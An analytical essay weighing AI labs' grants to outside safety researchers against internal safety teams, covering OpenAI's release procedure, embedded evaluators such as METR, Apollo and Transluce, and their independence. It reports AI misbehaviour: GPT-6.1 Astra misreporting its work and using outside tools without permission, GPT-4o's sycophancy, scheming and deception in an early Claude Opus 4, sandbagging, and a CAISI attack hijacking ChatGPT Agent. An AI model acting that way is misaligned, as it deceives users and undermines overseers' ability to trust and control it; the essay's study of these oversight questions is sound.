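Lab staff have a large advantage over outsiders only if the speed-up, *u*, grows a lot during the delay before outsiders get the same models. In the forecast, *u* rises from 84 to 1,700 between February and May 2029, doubling about every three weeks. If it doubled once a year instead, outsiders who were three months behind would work only 16% more slowly than lab staff.

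The advocates also concede that the table probably overstates the gap, because many outside groups work on policy or conceptual questions, where AI helps less than with software. In June they thought it plausible that labs would stop releasing their best models widely after that generation. Labs have since released stronger models, although they also have some they haven't released.

The gap is much smaller today. If AI now makes a lab's research about twice as fast, in line with METR's figure for Anthropic, even an outsider who used no AI would work about half as fast as the lab. Outsiders who use the best public models are closer to the lab's speed.

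A newer model could also be worse than an older one at helping with safety research. Suppose a lab's new model doubles a team's output on most research, but a flaw in its training means that a safety team gets only 25% more done. If an older model without the flaw adds 50%, an outsider with only the older model gets more help than the lab's safety team does, at least until the lab's staff notice and go back to the older model.

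The advocates are more convincing when they say that labs can share unreleased models if they want to. In 2026 Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model to outside organisations that run critical software, so they could find security flaws before attackers did and fix them. It mostly chose organisations whose failure would harm a lot of people, and few if any of them were safety research groups. A lab that can do this for a software company could do it for a university, though it would have to trust the university's security.

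### What open-weight models can replace

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but outsiders have white-box access to the open ones, which for many questions is better than limited access to a newer model. For example, the outside researchers who traced emergent misalignment inside a model needed full access to one that showed the effect, and it didn't matter much that stronger models existed.

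The topics that Thinking Machines suggested for its August 2026 grants give an idea of how much outsiders can study in this way. One is whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computers more than its skill at attacking them. A researcher would train a model on defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws, and measure how much it improved at both defense and attack. Another is whether safeguards can survive further training, including training meant to remove them. The company also asks for filters that remove dangerous material from training data without discarding too much ordinary science, and for ways to predict when a model will start to exploit flaws in its reward.

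Several of these questions are about open-weight models themselves. A company can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them, so it matters a great deal whether someone could undo the safety training with a week's work. Outside researchers are well placed to find out, because they have the same access to the model as anyone who might try.

Experiments on open-weight models can't show whether a result holds for a particular closed model. Only a lab can test, for example, whether its own way of teaching a model values is as fragile as the one Baines and colleagues tested. A lag of a few months can also keep outsiders from seeing a problem at all, because problems limited to the most capable models first appear in models that outsiders can't yet retrain or inspect internally, and often can't use.

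### Which work outsiders can do

Outsiders can already do a large part of safety research. They can prove theorems about debate, test training methods on open-weight models, look for jailbreaks in public models and write tests that labs later use. They can also develop methods for finding hidden aims, using the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues published. The critics are wrong about all this work. A lab's staff might do some of it faster, but it doesn't require them.

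With more access, outsiders could also audit a closed model for hidden aims, measure what it can do without its safeguards, trace a strange behaviour to the training data, or check a lab's account of its monitoring. METR has shown that an outside group can do this last check well. Outsiders would also need more access to study how products affect their users, because that research requires the company's records of conversations.

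Larger grants wouldn't solve this problem. A university with twice the funding still couldn't search a lab's training data without permission, which would take the lab some staff time and create some risk of a leak. A lab that funds outside researchers generously but is reluctant to give them access is therefore paying for the research that depends least on access.

Employees have to do most of the remaining work, such as testing a model repeatedly while it is still in training, or responding within hours when a safeguard fails. METR could tell Anthropic that its monitoring looked weak, but couldn't rebuild it. A lab could hire a contractor to do that, but the contractor would need daily access to the company's code, computers and engineers, and would effectively be doing an employee's job.

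## Who can change a deployment decision

Critics of outside funding also claim that outsiders have no influence on which models a lab releases, however much access they get. OpenAI has published its procedure for these decisions, so this claim can be checked for at least one company.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a big enough step up in ability. OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the "High" level if it would make existing dangers significantly worse, and "Critical" if it would create new ones.

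Staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. They decide in advance what score would suggest the model has reached one of the levels. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders. The group can conclude that the model is below High, conclude that it has reached High or Critical, or ask for a closer investigation, which may include tests by outside experts.

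If the model has reached High, staff write another report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that harm, how well they work and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends releasing the model, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

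The group can't stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. Only OpenAI's board can overrule that decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

| Step | Who acts | Role for an evaluator under contract | Role for a grant holder |
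|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which dangers to look for | Safety staff | Advice | Published research; feedback from academics |
| Testing the model | Safety staff | Extra tests, if OpenAI wants them | A published test that staff choose to run |
| Judging the results and the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Attacks on the safeguards or an expert opinion, on request | An expert opinion, on request |
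| Deciding on release | Chief executive or delegate | None | None |
| Reversing the decision | Board | None | None |

OpenAI decides whether outsiders take part. It promises to work with outside evaluators only if it judges that a model "warrants deeper testing" and suitable evaluators are available. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI likewise says only that it "may" ask outside experts for help and "may" rely on public research.

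Grant holders are most likely to influence a deployment decision through public research. OpenAI has a separate list of abilities that it wants to understand better before it sets firm levels for them, and it has committed to studying them with outside experts. One is sandbagging, which Bergemann and his co-authors analysed with money from the Alignment Project. Their paper could affect how OpenAI interprets its tests if a staff member brought it up, though they would probably never find out.

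OpenAI's employees have rights that grant holders lack. Any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, though the company may withhold highly sensitive details. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework, and the company has promised to investigate. A grant holder usually learns the results when the company publishes them with the model.

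At least one professor has had power over OpenAI's releases. In September 2024 Altman left the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety, and again described it as overseeing major releases in a February 2025 update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The year before he became chair, Kolter had co-written a paper on generating jailbreaks automatically, some of which worked on ChatGPT. His research may have helped him get the position, but his authority came from his seat on the board.

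What happens in practice may also differ from the written procedure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework doesn't assign the tests to a particular team, so OpenAI could comply with it fully with far fewer testers.

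The company's leaders can also change the rules. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was doing so in August 2026, when a model called Astra was close to that level in cybersecurity. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical and that this required stronger safeguards. The company released it as GPT-6 Astra later that month. The staff's finding put conditions on the release but didn't stop it, and no outsider could have made OpenAI use that much computing power for monitoring.

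### One model shelved, another released

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company cancelled the launch because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing.

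Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more willing to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. But it was OpenAI's best model yet at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain publicly confirmed the decision to shelve the model, saying that the company wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when released to users (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

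This is good evidence that an internal team can change a release. The staff had the model before anyone else, could compare its results with its predecessor's, and could report them to people with the power to cancel the launch. An evaluator under contract with early access might have found the same faults, but a grant holder could not have, because OpenAI never made the model public.

Zeff calls the cancellation a rare example of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, so it doesn't show that internal teams usually get their way. Cancelling also hurt OpenAI's business less than it might seem. The company still had a new model to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't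 want an agent that misreports its work. A harder test of the safety team's authority would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team objected to.

OpenAI had faced something close to that test in April 2025, when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the update with everyone else's. OpenAI released the update on 25 April.

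In its account of the mistake, OpenAI admitted that none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's own researchers had about as much influence on this decision as a university group would have had. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was giving the numbers more weight than the testers' judgment.

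Published research hadn't helped either. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. Eighteen months later OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a bigger role in training GPT-4o, and the company thinks this weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The paper was free to read, and OpenAI employed plenty of people who could understand it.

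Users noticed within days, and many posted absurd examples of the model's praise. OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, then began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change training and strengthen guardrails for honesty. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

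Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception. The new rule may have helped Jain's team, but Zeff also mentions a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, which would have made any company more cautious. The staff in 2026 also had measurements, while the testers in 2025 had only a feeling. This suggests an internal team gains influence when it turns its worries into tests the company has agreed to take seriously. A grant can pay an outsider to develop such a test.

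### Faults that outsiders found

ChatGPT's users had no special access, contract or grant, yet their complaints got a model withdrawn in three days. But those complaints came only after the model's release, when the harm had begun. If a faulty model could help someone make a biological weapon, complaints might come too late.

Government testers have found faults that led labs to change their products. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, later tested the released version, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's other protections seemed at first to make the flaws harmless, but CAISI combined the flaws with a trick that took control of the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the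 time. A skilled attacker could have used it to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The finding changed the product quickly because the fault was easy to demonstrate and fix, and OpenAI had no reason to want it there. CAISI didn't need any authority over the company. The case is weak evidence of what would happen if a tester's finding meant a three-month delay.

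Testers have also found faults before release. Anthropic let the American and British government institutes attack early versions of the safeguards for its 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. One way of disguising harmful requests worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method. The British institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded to some of them by making engineering fixes or retraining its filters.

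The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded 60 grants. No lab appears to have credited any of them with a change to a release, partly because the grants are recent and many pay for theory. The institute's testers have helped change products at two labs, but they had advantages that a larger grant wouldn't buy, including access to unreleased safeguards they could attack and lab engineers who were waiting for their reports.

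Evaluators working under agreements with labs have had some influence too. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. That is the closest any such evaluator has publicly come to opposing a release. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model, saying that the behaviour came largely from a problem it had since mostly fixed, and released a later version that May. Anthropic's staff had found the same underlying problem in their own tests, so it's hard to tell how much Apollo's advice added beyond letting the public know that an outside group had objected.

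OpenAI's outside assessors changed how the company tested gpt-oss, but there is no sign that they changed the decision to release it. Outside advice would matter most in deciding whether to release an open-weight model, because the company can't undo the release.

The best example of influence from a research grant is SecureBio's virology test, which OpenAI now includes among its outside evaluations. A model's score can help a lab judge how strong the model's safeguards need to be. The grant holder doesn't take part in that decision, and one test among many will rarely settle it, but the test can keep affecting releases for years after the grant ends.

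Outsiders have also shaped the rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that its approach draws on "Responsible Scaling Policies", which METR first proposed. Under such a policy, a lab states in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without particular safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds the same features across several companies' policies, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. METR had no power over any release when it made the proposal in 2023, but its idea has probably affected more releases since then than any single test. The companies still wrote the final policies and kept the release decisions for themselves.

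The critics' claim is therefore too strong for outsiders in general, since government testers, evaluators, ordinary users and a nonprofit with a good proposal have all changed what labs do. But the claim is close to true for researchers who receive grants from labs, at least in the few months before a release.

### Informing a lab and changing its incentives

Some people in AI safety argued in 2026 that insiders and outsiders should try to influence labs in different ways. Insiders know how a model was trained and can talk to the company's leaders, so they are better placed to improve the lab's understanding of the risks. Outsiders can more easily change the lab's incentives by explaining the risks to governments and the public. This is harder for employees because the lab controls their jobs and shares and binds them with confidentiality agreements, and legislators may not see them as neutral.

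Suppose a lab cares only about its own interests. Let *B* be what it gains by releasing a model now instead of waiting, *p* the probability it assigns to a serious failure, and *C* what such a failure would cost the company. The lab releases the model if

*B* > *pC*.

On this view, insiders mainly change *p* and outsiders mainly change *C*. Suppose releasing a model without delay is worth $50 million to a lab, the lab thinks the chance of a serious failure (*p*) is 5%, and a failure would cost it $200 million (*C*). The expected loss is $10 million, so the lab goes ahead. If its safety team shows that the chance is 20%, the expected loss rises to $40 million, and the lab still goes ahead. It also goes ahead if a new law doubles the cost of a failure to $400 million but the lab still believes the chance is 5%, because the expected loss is then $20 million. If both happen, the expected loss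 is $80 million, which is more than the lab gains by releasing without delay.

In this example, neither the team nor the law achieves anything alone, so they are complements in the same sense as research staff and outside knowledge. This result depends on the numbers. If the safety team had put the chance of failure at 30%, it would have stopped the release without the law.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument fairly well. Staff told the company's leaders how the model behaved, and after a summer of bad publicity the leaders had more reason to fear another incident. OpenAI's testers had given a vague warning about GPT-4o, but figures showing that users were happy outweighed it. Public ridicule then made flattery a liability, and OpenAI gave its testers' views more weight. People who make this argument also cite jailbreaks, which labs may have worked harder to prevent because outsiders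 kept publishing new ones.

The CAISI case is a counterexample, because the outsiders improved OpenAI's understanding by finding something its own staff had missed. Anthropic also learned from government testers that its safeguards had a general weakness. Employees can change a lab's incentives by threatening to resign, join a competitor or go to the press, and the people who make the argument accept this. How much each group can tell a lab seems to depend more on access and skill than on who employs them.

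Grant holders have little influence over deployment decisions. Most know too little about the next model to change the lab's estimate of its risks. They are free to criticise the lab in public, but a paper about debate theory or a small open-weight model rarely embarrasses a lab. Funding theory would therefore suit a lab that wanted outside research without outside pressure, though that doesn't show that OpenAI had this motive.

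### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats internal capacity and outside evaluation as separate duties. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Companies that sign the Code must assign responsibility for serious risks to particular people at different levels of the organisation. Management must then ensure these people have appropriate resources, which the Code lists as staff, money, access to information and computing power. This is close to what internal safety capacity means here, except that the Code deals with authority separately, when it assigns responsibilities. Superalignment was publicly promised computing power but had no good way to enforce the promise. Under the Code, a company that gave its risk managers far too few resources would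 be breaking a commitment that a regulator can ask about.

The Code also requires a company to have independent outside evaluators test its model for serious risks, in addition to running its own tests. It allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

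Meeting one duty doesn't meet the other. A company's own staff are not independent evaluators, however large its safety team is. Hiring METR to test a model doesn't give the company's risk managers the staff or computing power they need, although money those managers control and choose to spend on contractors could reasonably count as part of their resources. A research grant meets neither duty. For example, OpenAI's money for the Alignment Project went to researchers who aren't responsible for the company's risks and aren't testing its models.

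OpenAI's public documents are vaguer than the Code on both points. Its governance framework doesn't mention the duty to provide resources, and it says the company "may" use independent evaluators, whereas the Code generally requires them. The framework is a summary of what OpenAI gives regulators, so the full version may be firmer. California law requires less than the Code. Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and a company can comply by disclosing that it used none.

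The Code's weak point is the word "appropriate", which sets no minimum number of staff or share of computing power. To judge whether OpenAI's resources were appropriate, a regulator would have to ask how many people tested GPT-6.1 Astra, how long they had and how much computing power they used. The same figures would help show whether a smaller team at the company could have found the model's faults.

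## How independent outside and inside researchers are

Supporters of outside funding say it pays for people who can tell a lab, or the public, things that the lab's own staff can't. Whether outside researchers can do this depends on how easily the lab could suppress an unwelcome finding or punish researchers for it. To judge that, readers can check who chooses the project, who pays for it, who controls access to the models and records, who can block publication, and who can end the researcher's job.

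A lab may need only one of these powers to keep a finding private. A tenured professor has little to fear from OpenAI, but can't report on a model that OpenAI won't let outsiders see. Several weak powers can also combine to block most findings. If each of the five gives a lab a 20% chance of stopping an embarrassing finding, and these chances are unrelated, only about a third of such findings (0.8⁵) will become public.

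### Employees and publication review

Employees formally have the least independence, because the lab holds all five powers, but their actual freedom has varied. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that researchers could still do work with no commercial use then, but that staying insulated from the business side is probably harder now. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to commercialise their products and restrict what staff could publish.

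A former OpenAI employee called the company's vetting of research an "enormous apparatus". Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. A former researcher said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

Holding worrying papers to a stricter standard than encouraging ones does more damage than holding all papers to a strict standard would. Suppose a lab's staff write ten encouraging papers and ten worrying ones, and reviewers approve nine of the encouraging ones but only five of the others. The public sees 14 papers, of which 64% are encouraging, although only half of those written were. Counting rejected papers would still miss some of the effect, because researchers who expect trouble getting approval may never start a project.

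This evidence is limited because it comes from one or two people who spoke anonymously. The review process also doesn't stop all bad news, since OpenAI has published plenty of unflattering material, including its admission that none of its release tests would have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

Employees can also be useful without publishing anything. OpenAI's staff got GPT-6.1 Astra shelved by raising concerns inside the company. For such warnings, freedom to publish matters less than whether employees can speak frankly without risking their jobs.

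### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to SecurityWeek, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

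Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Without seeing what the three researchers sent, outsiders can't tell whether they broke the rules, or whether OpenAI would have punished a similar breach on another subject as harshly. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty. A professor who upset OpenAI in the same way might lose a grant but would keep their job.

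The dismissals could also make outside researchers less effective. OpenAI has since agreed to let four groups, including METR, work inside the company, and such groups learn a lot from talking to staff. If employees are nervous about talking to METR, it will learn less, whatever its agreement with OpenAI allows.

### Grants and fellowships

Researchers with grants from the Alignment Project do well on most of the five tests. They propose their own projects, and the UK AI Security Institute decides which to fund. OpenAI doesn't employ them or pay them directly, so it has no obvious way to block their papers or end their careers.

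The institute itself is less independent because it also tests unreleased models. It needs the labs' cooperation to do this, so it has some reason not to offend them. There is no sign that this affected its choice of projects.

A fellow with a mentor at a lab is much closer to an employee. The lab selects the fellow, pays the stipend and supplies the mentor, who often proposes the project. The fellowship ends after a few months, so the lab can part with a fellow without firing them. The prospect of a permanent job is a stronger influence. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows got one, and a fellow who wants one has good reason to produce work the mentor will like.

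The fellow's position does little harm in many projects. If the project is a method for blocking jailbreaks, for example, the lab wants to know whether it works. The position is a bigger problem when the question is whether the lab is behaving responsibly, because a mentor is unlikely to propose that project and a fellow who wants a job at the lab is unlikely to ask for it.

### How access can restrain criticism

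Researchers can refuse an AI company's money and still depend on the company. METR is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier labs. But it uses a significant amount of free tokens from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. If the companies stopped providing them, METR could use donations to pay for public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

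METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. It produced the other three without any company's involvement, and they covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose parameters anyone could download. If METR fell out with OpenAI or Anthropic, it could still test their products after release, but it would lose access to the early versions and raw chains of thought that make its reports valuable.

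An evaluator in this position may decide that some criticisms aren't worth the risk. Let *V* be the value it places on publishing a claim, *A* the value of its access to the lab, and *q* the extra chance of losing that access if it publishes. It publishes if

*V* > *qA*.

If access is worth 100 and an unflattering claim adds a 5% chance of losing it, the evaluator will leave out any such claim worth less than 5 but still publish one worth 50. Minor criticisms should therefore be left out more often than serious ones.

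In its early 2026 report on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, METR similarly admitted that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its process and some of its judgement calls. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

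A careful evaluator might have dropped weak claims anyway. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because they would be especially useful to a legislator deciding which lab needs the closest supervision. METR also let companies withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their private information. Four companies stayed, and readers can't know whether a fifth withdrew. If one did, the remaining four may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

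METR has been blunt on more important matters, as in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested Anthropic would have told readers more by saying that AI speeds up its research by a factor of roughly two, rather than less than two. So there is evidence that dependence has softened METR's criticism on smaller points, but none that METR has hidden a major danger.

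### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded assessors accept more restrictions than a grant holder would, in return for much better access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared these assessors to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, whom the banks can't remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

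Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, which also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges is right about the lack of authority. The social ties are a fair concern too, but METR still criticised Anthropic's risk report a month later.

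Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with METR meets the financial part of this standard well, because METR takes no payment. But six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

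For a report published on 5 November, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

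Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another researcher might interpret it differently but can't check. Readers get METR's honest opinion but have to take much of it on trust.

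OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in November, also leave the company with a lot of control. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which in auditing limit how soon people can move between an auditor and its client.

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. It can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether they get access beyond the original agreement. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds something alarming.

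Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. It can also take disputes directly to the committee, and it plans to tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. These protections are useful, but Transluce and OpenAI also plan a larger assessment in early 2027, with broader access, and haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second assessment.

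Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement keeps an employee's mistaken remark from being published as a finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark private if Apollo has no other evidence for it.

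OpenAI also influences what the assessors study. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but few auditors receive such an offer from a company they are assessing.

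By early December Apollo was complaining about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo complained during the pilot, so its dependence on OpenAI hasn't kept it quiet. Promises about publication also aren't enough, because a lab can limit what an assessor publishes by restricting its access, without having to redact much.

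Even so, the terms have improved. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval.

Payment may become a bigger problem as this work grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. With so much money at stake, Accenture would find it harder than METR to stop working with a lab that treated it badly.

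### Research without lab money

No lab can fire researchers or hold back papers at Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Its researchers will still need the labs' permission to use unreleased models, and they would be in serious trouble if Coefficient, their only funder so far, stopped supporting them.

Coefficient had already given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Even over two full years, that averages more than $8 million a month, which is more than OpenAI's entire $7.5 million for the Alignment Project.

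Researchers funded by philanthropists aren't necessarily independent of the labs' ideas. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Mechanistic interpretability is the detailed study of models' internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If Hendrycks is right, a lab can influence research it doesn't pay for.

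Where philanthropic money is available, a lab's cash adds fairly little. It can help a group avoid relying on a single donor, and through a fund like the Alignment Project it can reach economists and mathematicians outside the usual circle. But outsiders can get early models, training data and internal records only from a lab. METR refuses the labs' money but accepts access and tokens from them, which seems sensible.

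At present, the supporters' claim is most accurate for researchers who need the least from the lab. A lab that wanted to do more for independent research should therefore start by giving outside researchers access and promising not to withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

| Researcher | Who chooses the project | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can block publication | Who can end the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
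| Lab employee | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Fellow with a lab mentor | Fellow, often from mentors' ideas | Lab | Lab, beyond public and open-weight models | No formal veto known, but the mentor has influence | Ends after a few months; lab decides on any permanent job |
| Alignment Project grant holder | Researcher proposes, UK institute selects | Government, labs and other donors | Lab, if the work needs private models | No obvious role for a lab | University or other employer |
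| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | Anthropic | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | METR; Anthropic can end the access |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact and request delays; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Assessor's employer; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
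| Resolution researcher | Resolution | Coefficient Giving | Lab, for unreleased models | No lab | Resolution |

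## Whether outside spending reduces inside spending

Even a grant that pays for good, independent research may come partly out of the lab's own safety budget. Let *G* be the grant, *S*₁ the lab's internal safety spending after making it, and *S*₀ what the lab would have spent internally without it. The share of the grant that comes at the expense of internal work is

*d* = (*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *G*.

The value is 0 if the grant displaces no internal spending and 1 if it displaces an equal amount. It can be negative if a lab hires staff to follow up on the outside researchers' findings.

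Nobody can observe *S*₀, so the best evidence would come from a change in grants unrelated to how much a lab cares about safety. The UK AI Security Institute may have caused such a change when it said that a programme like the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026. If a lab had set money aside for a second round and then gave it to its own safety team, the grants were probably using money that the team would otherwise have received, but probably not if the lab spent the money on products instead.

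A lab's finance department could answer the question more directly, because it knows which budget paid for a grant and which of the safety team's requests the company turned down that year.

### What the labs disclose

Outsiders have much less information. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their AI safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

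The best figure for the size of OpenAI's safety staff came out in court, in the case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said that about 200 people there work on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). The teams Kolter described include alignment researchers, but also people who build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave, and conduct investigations.

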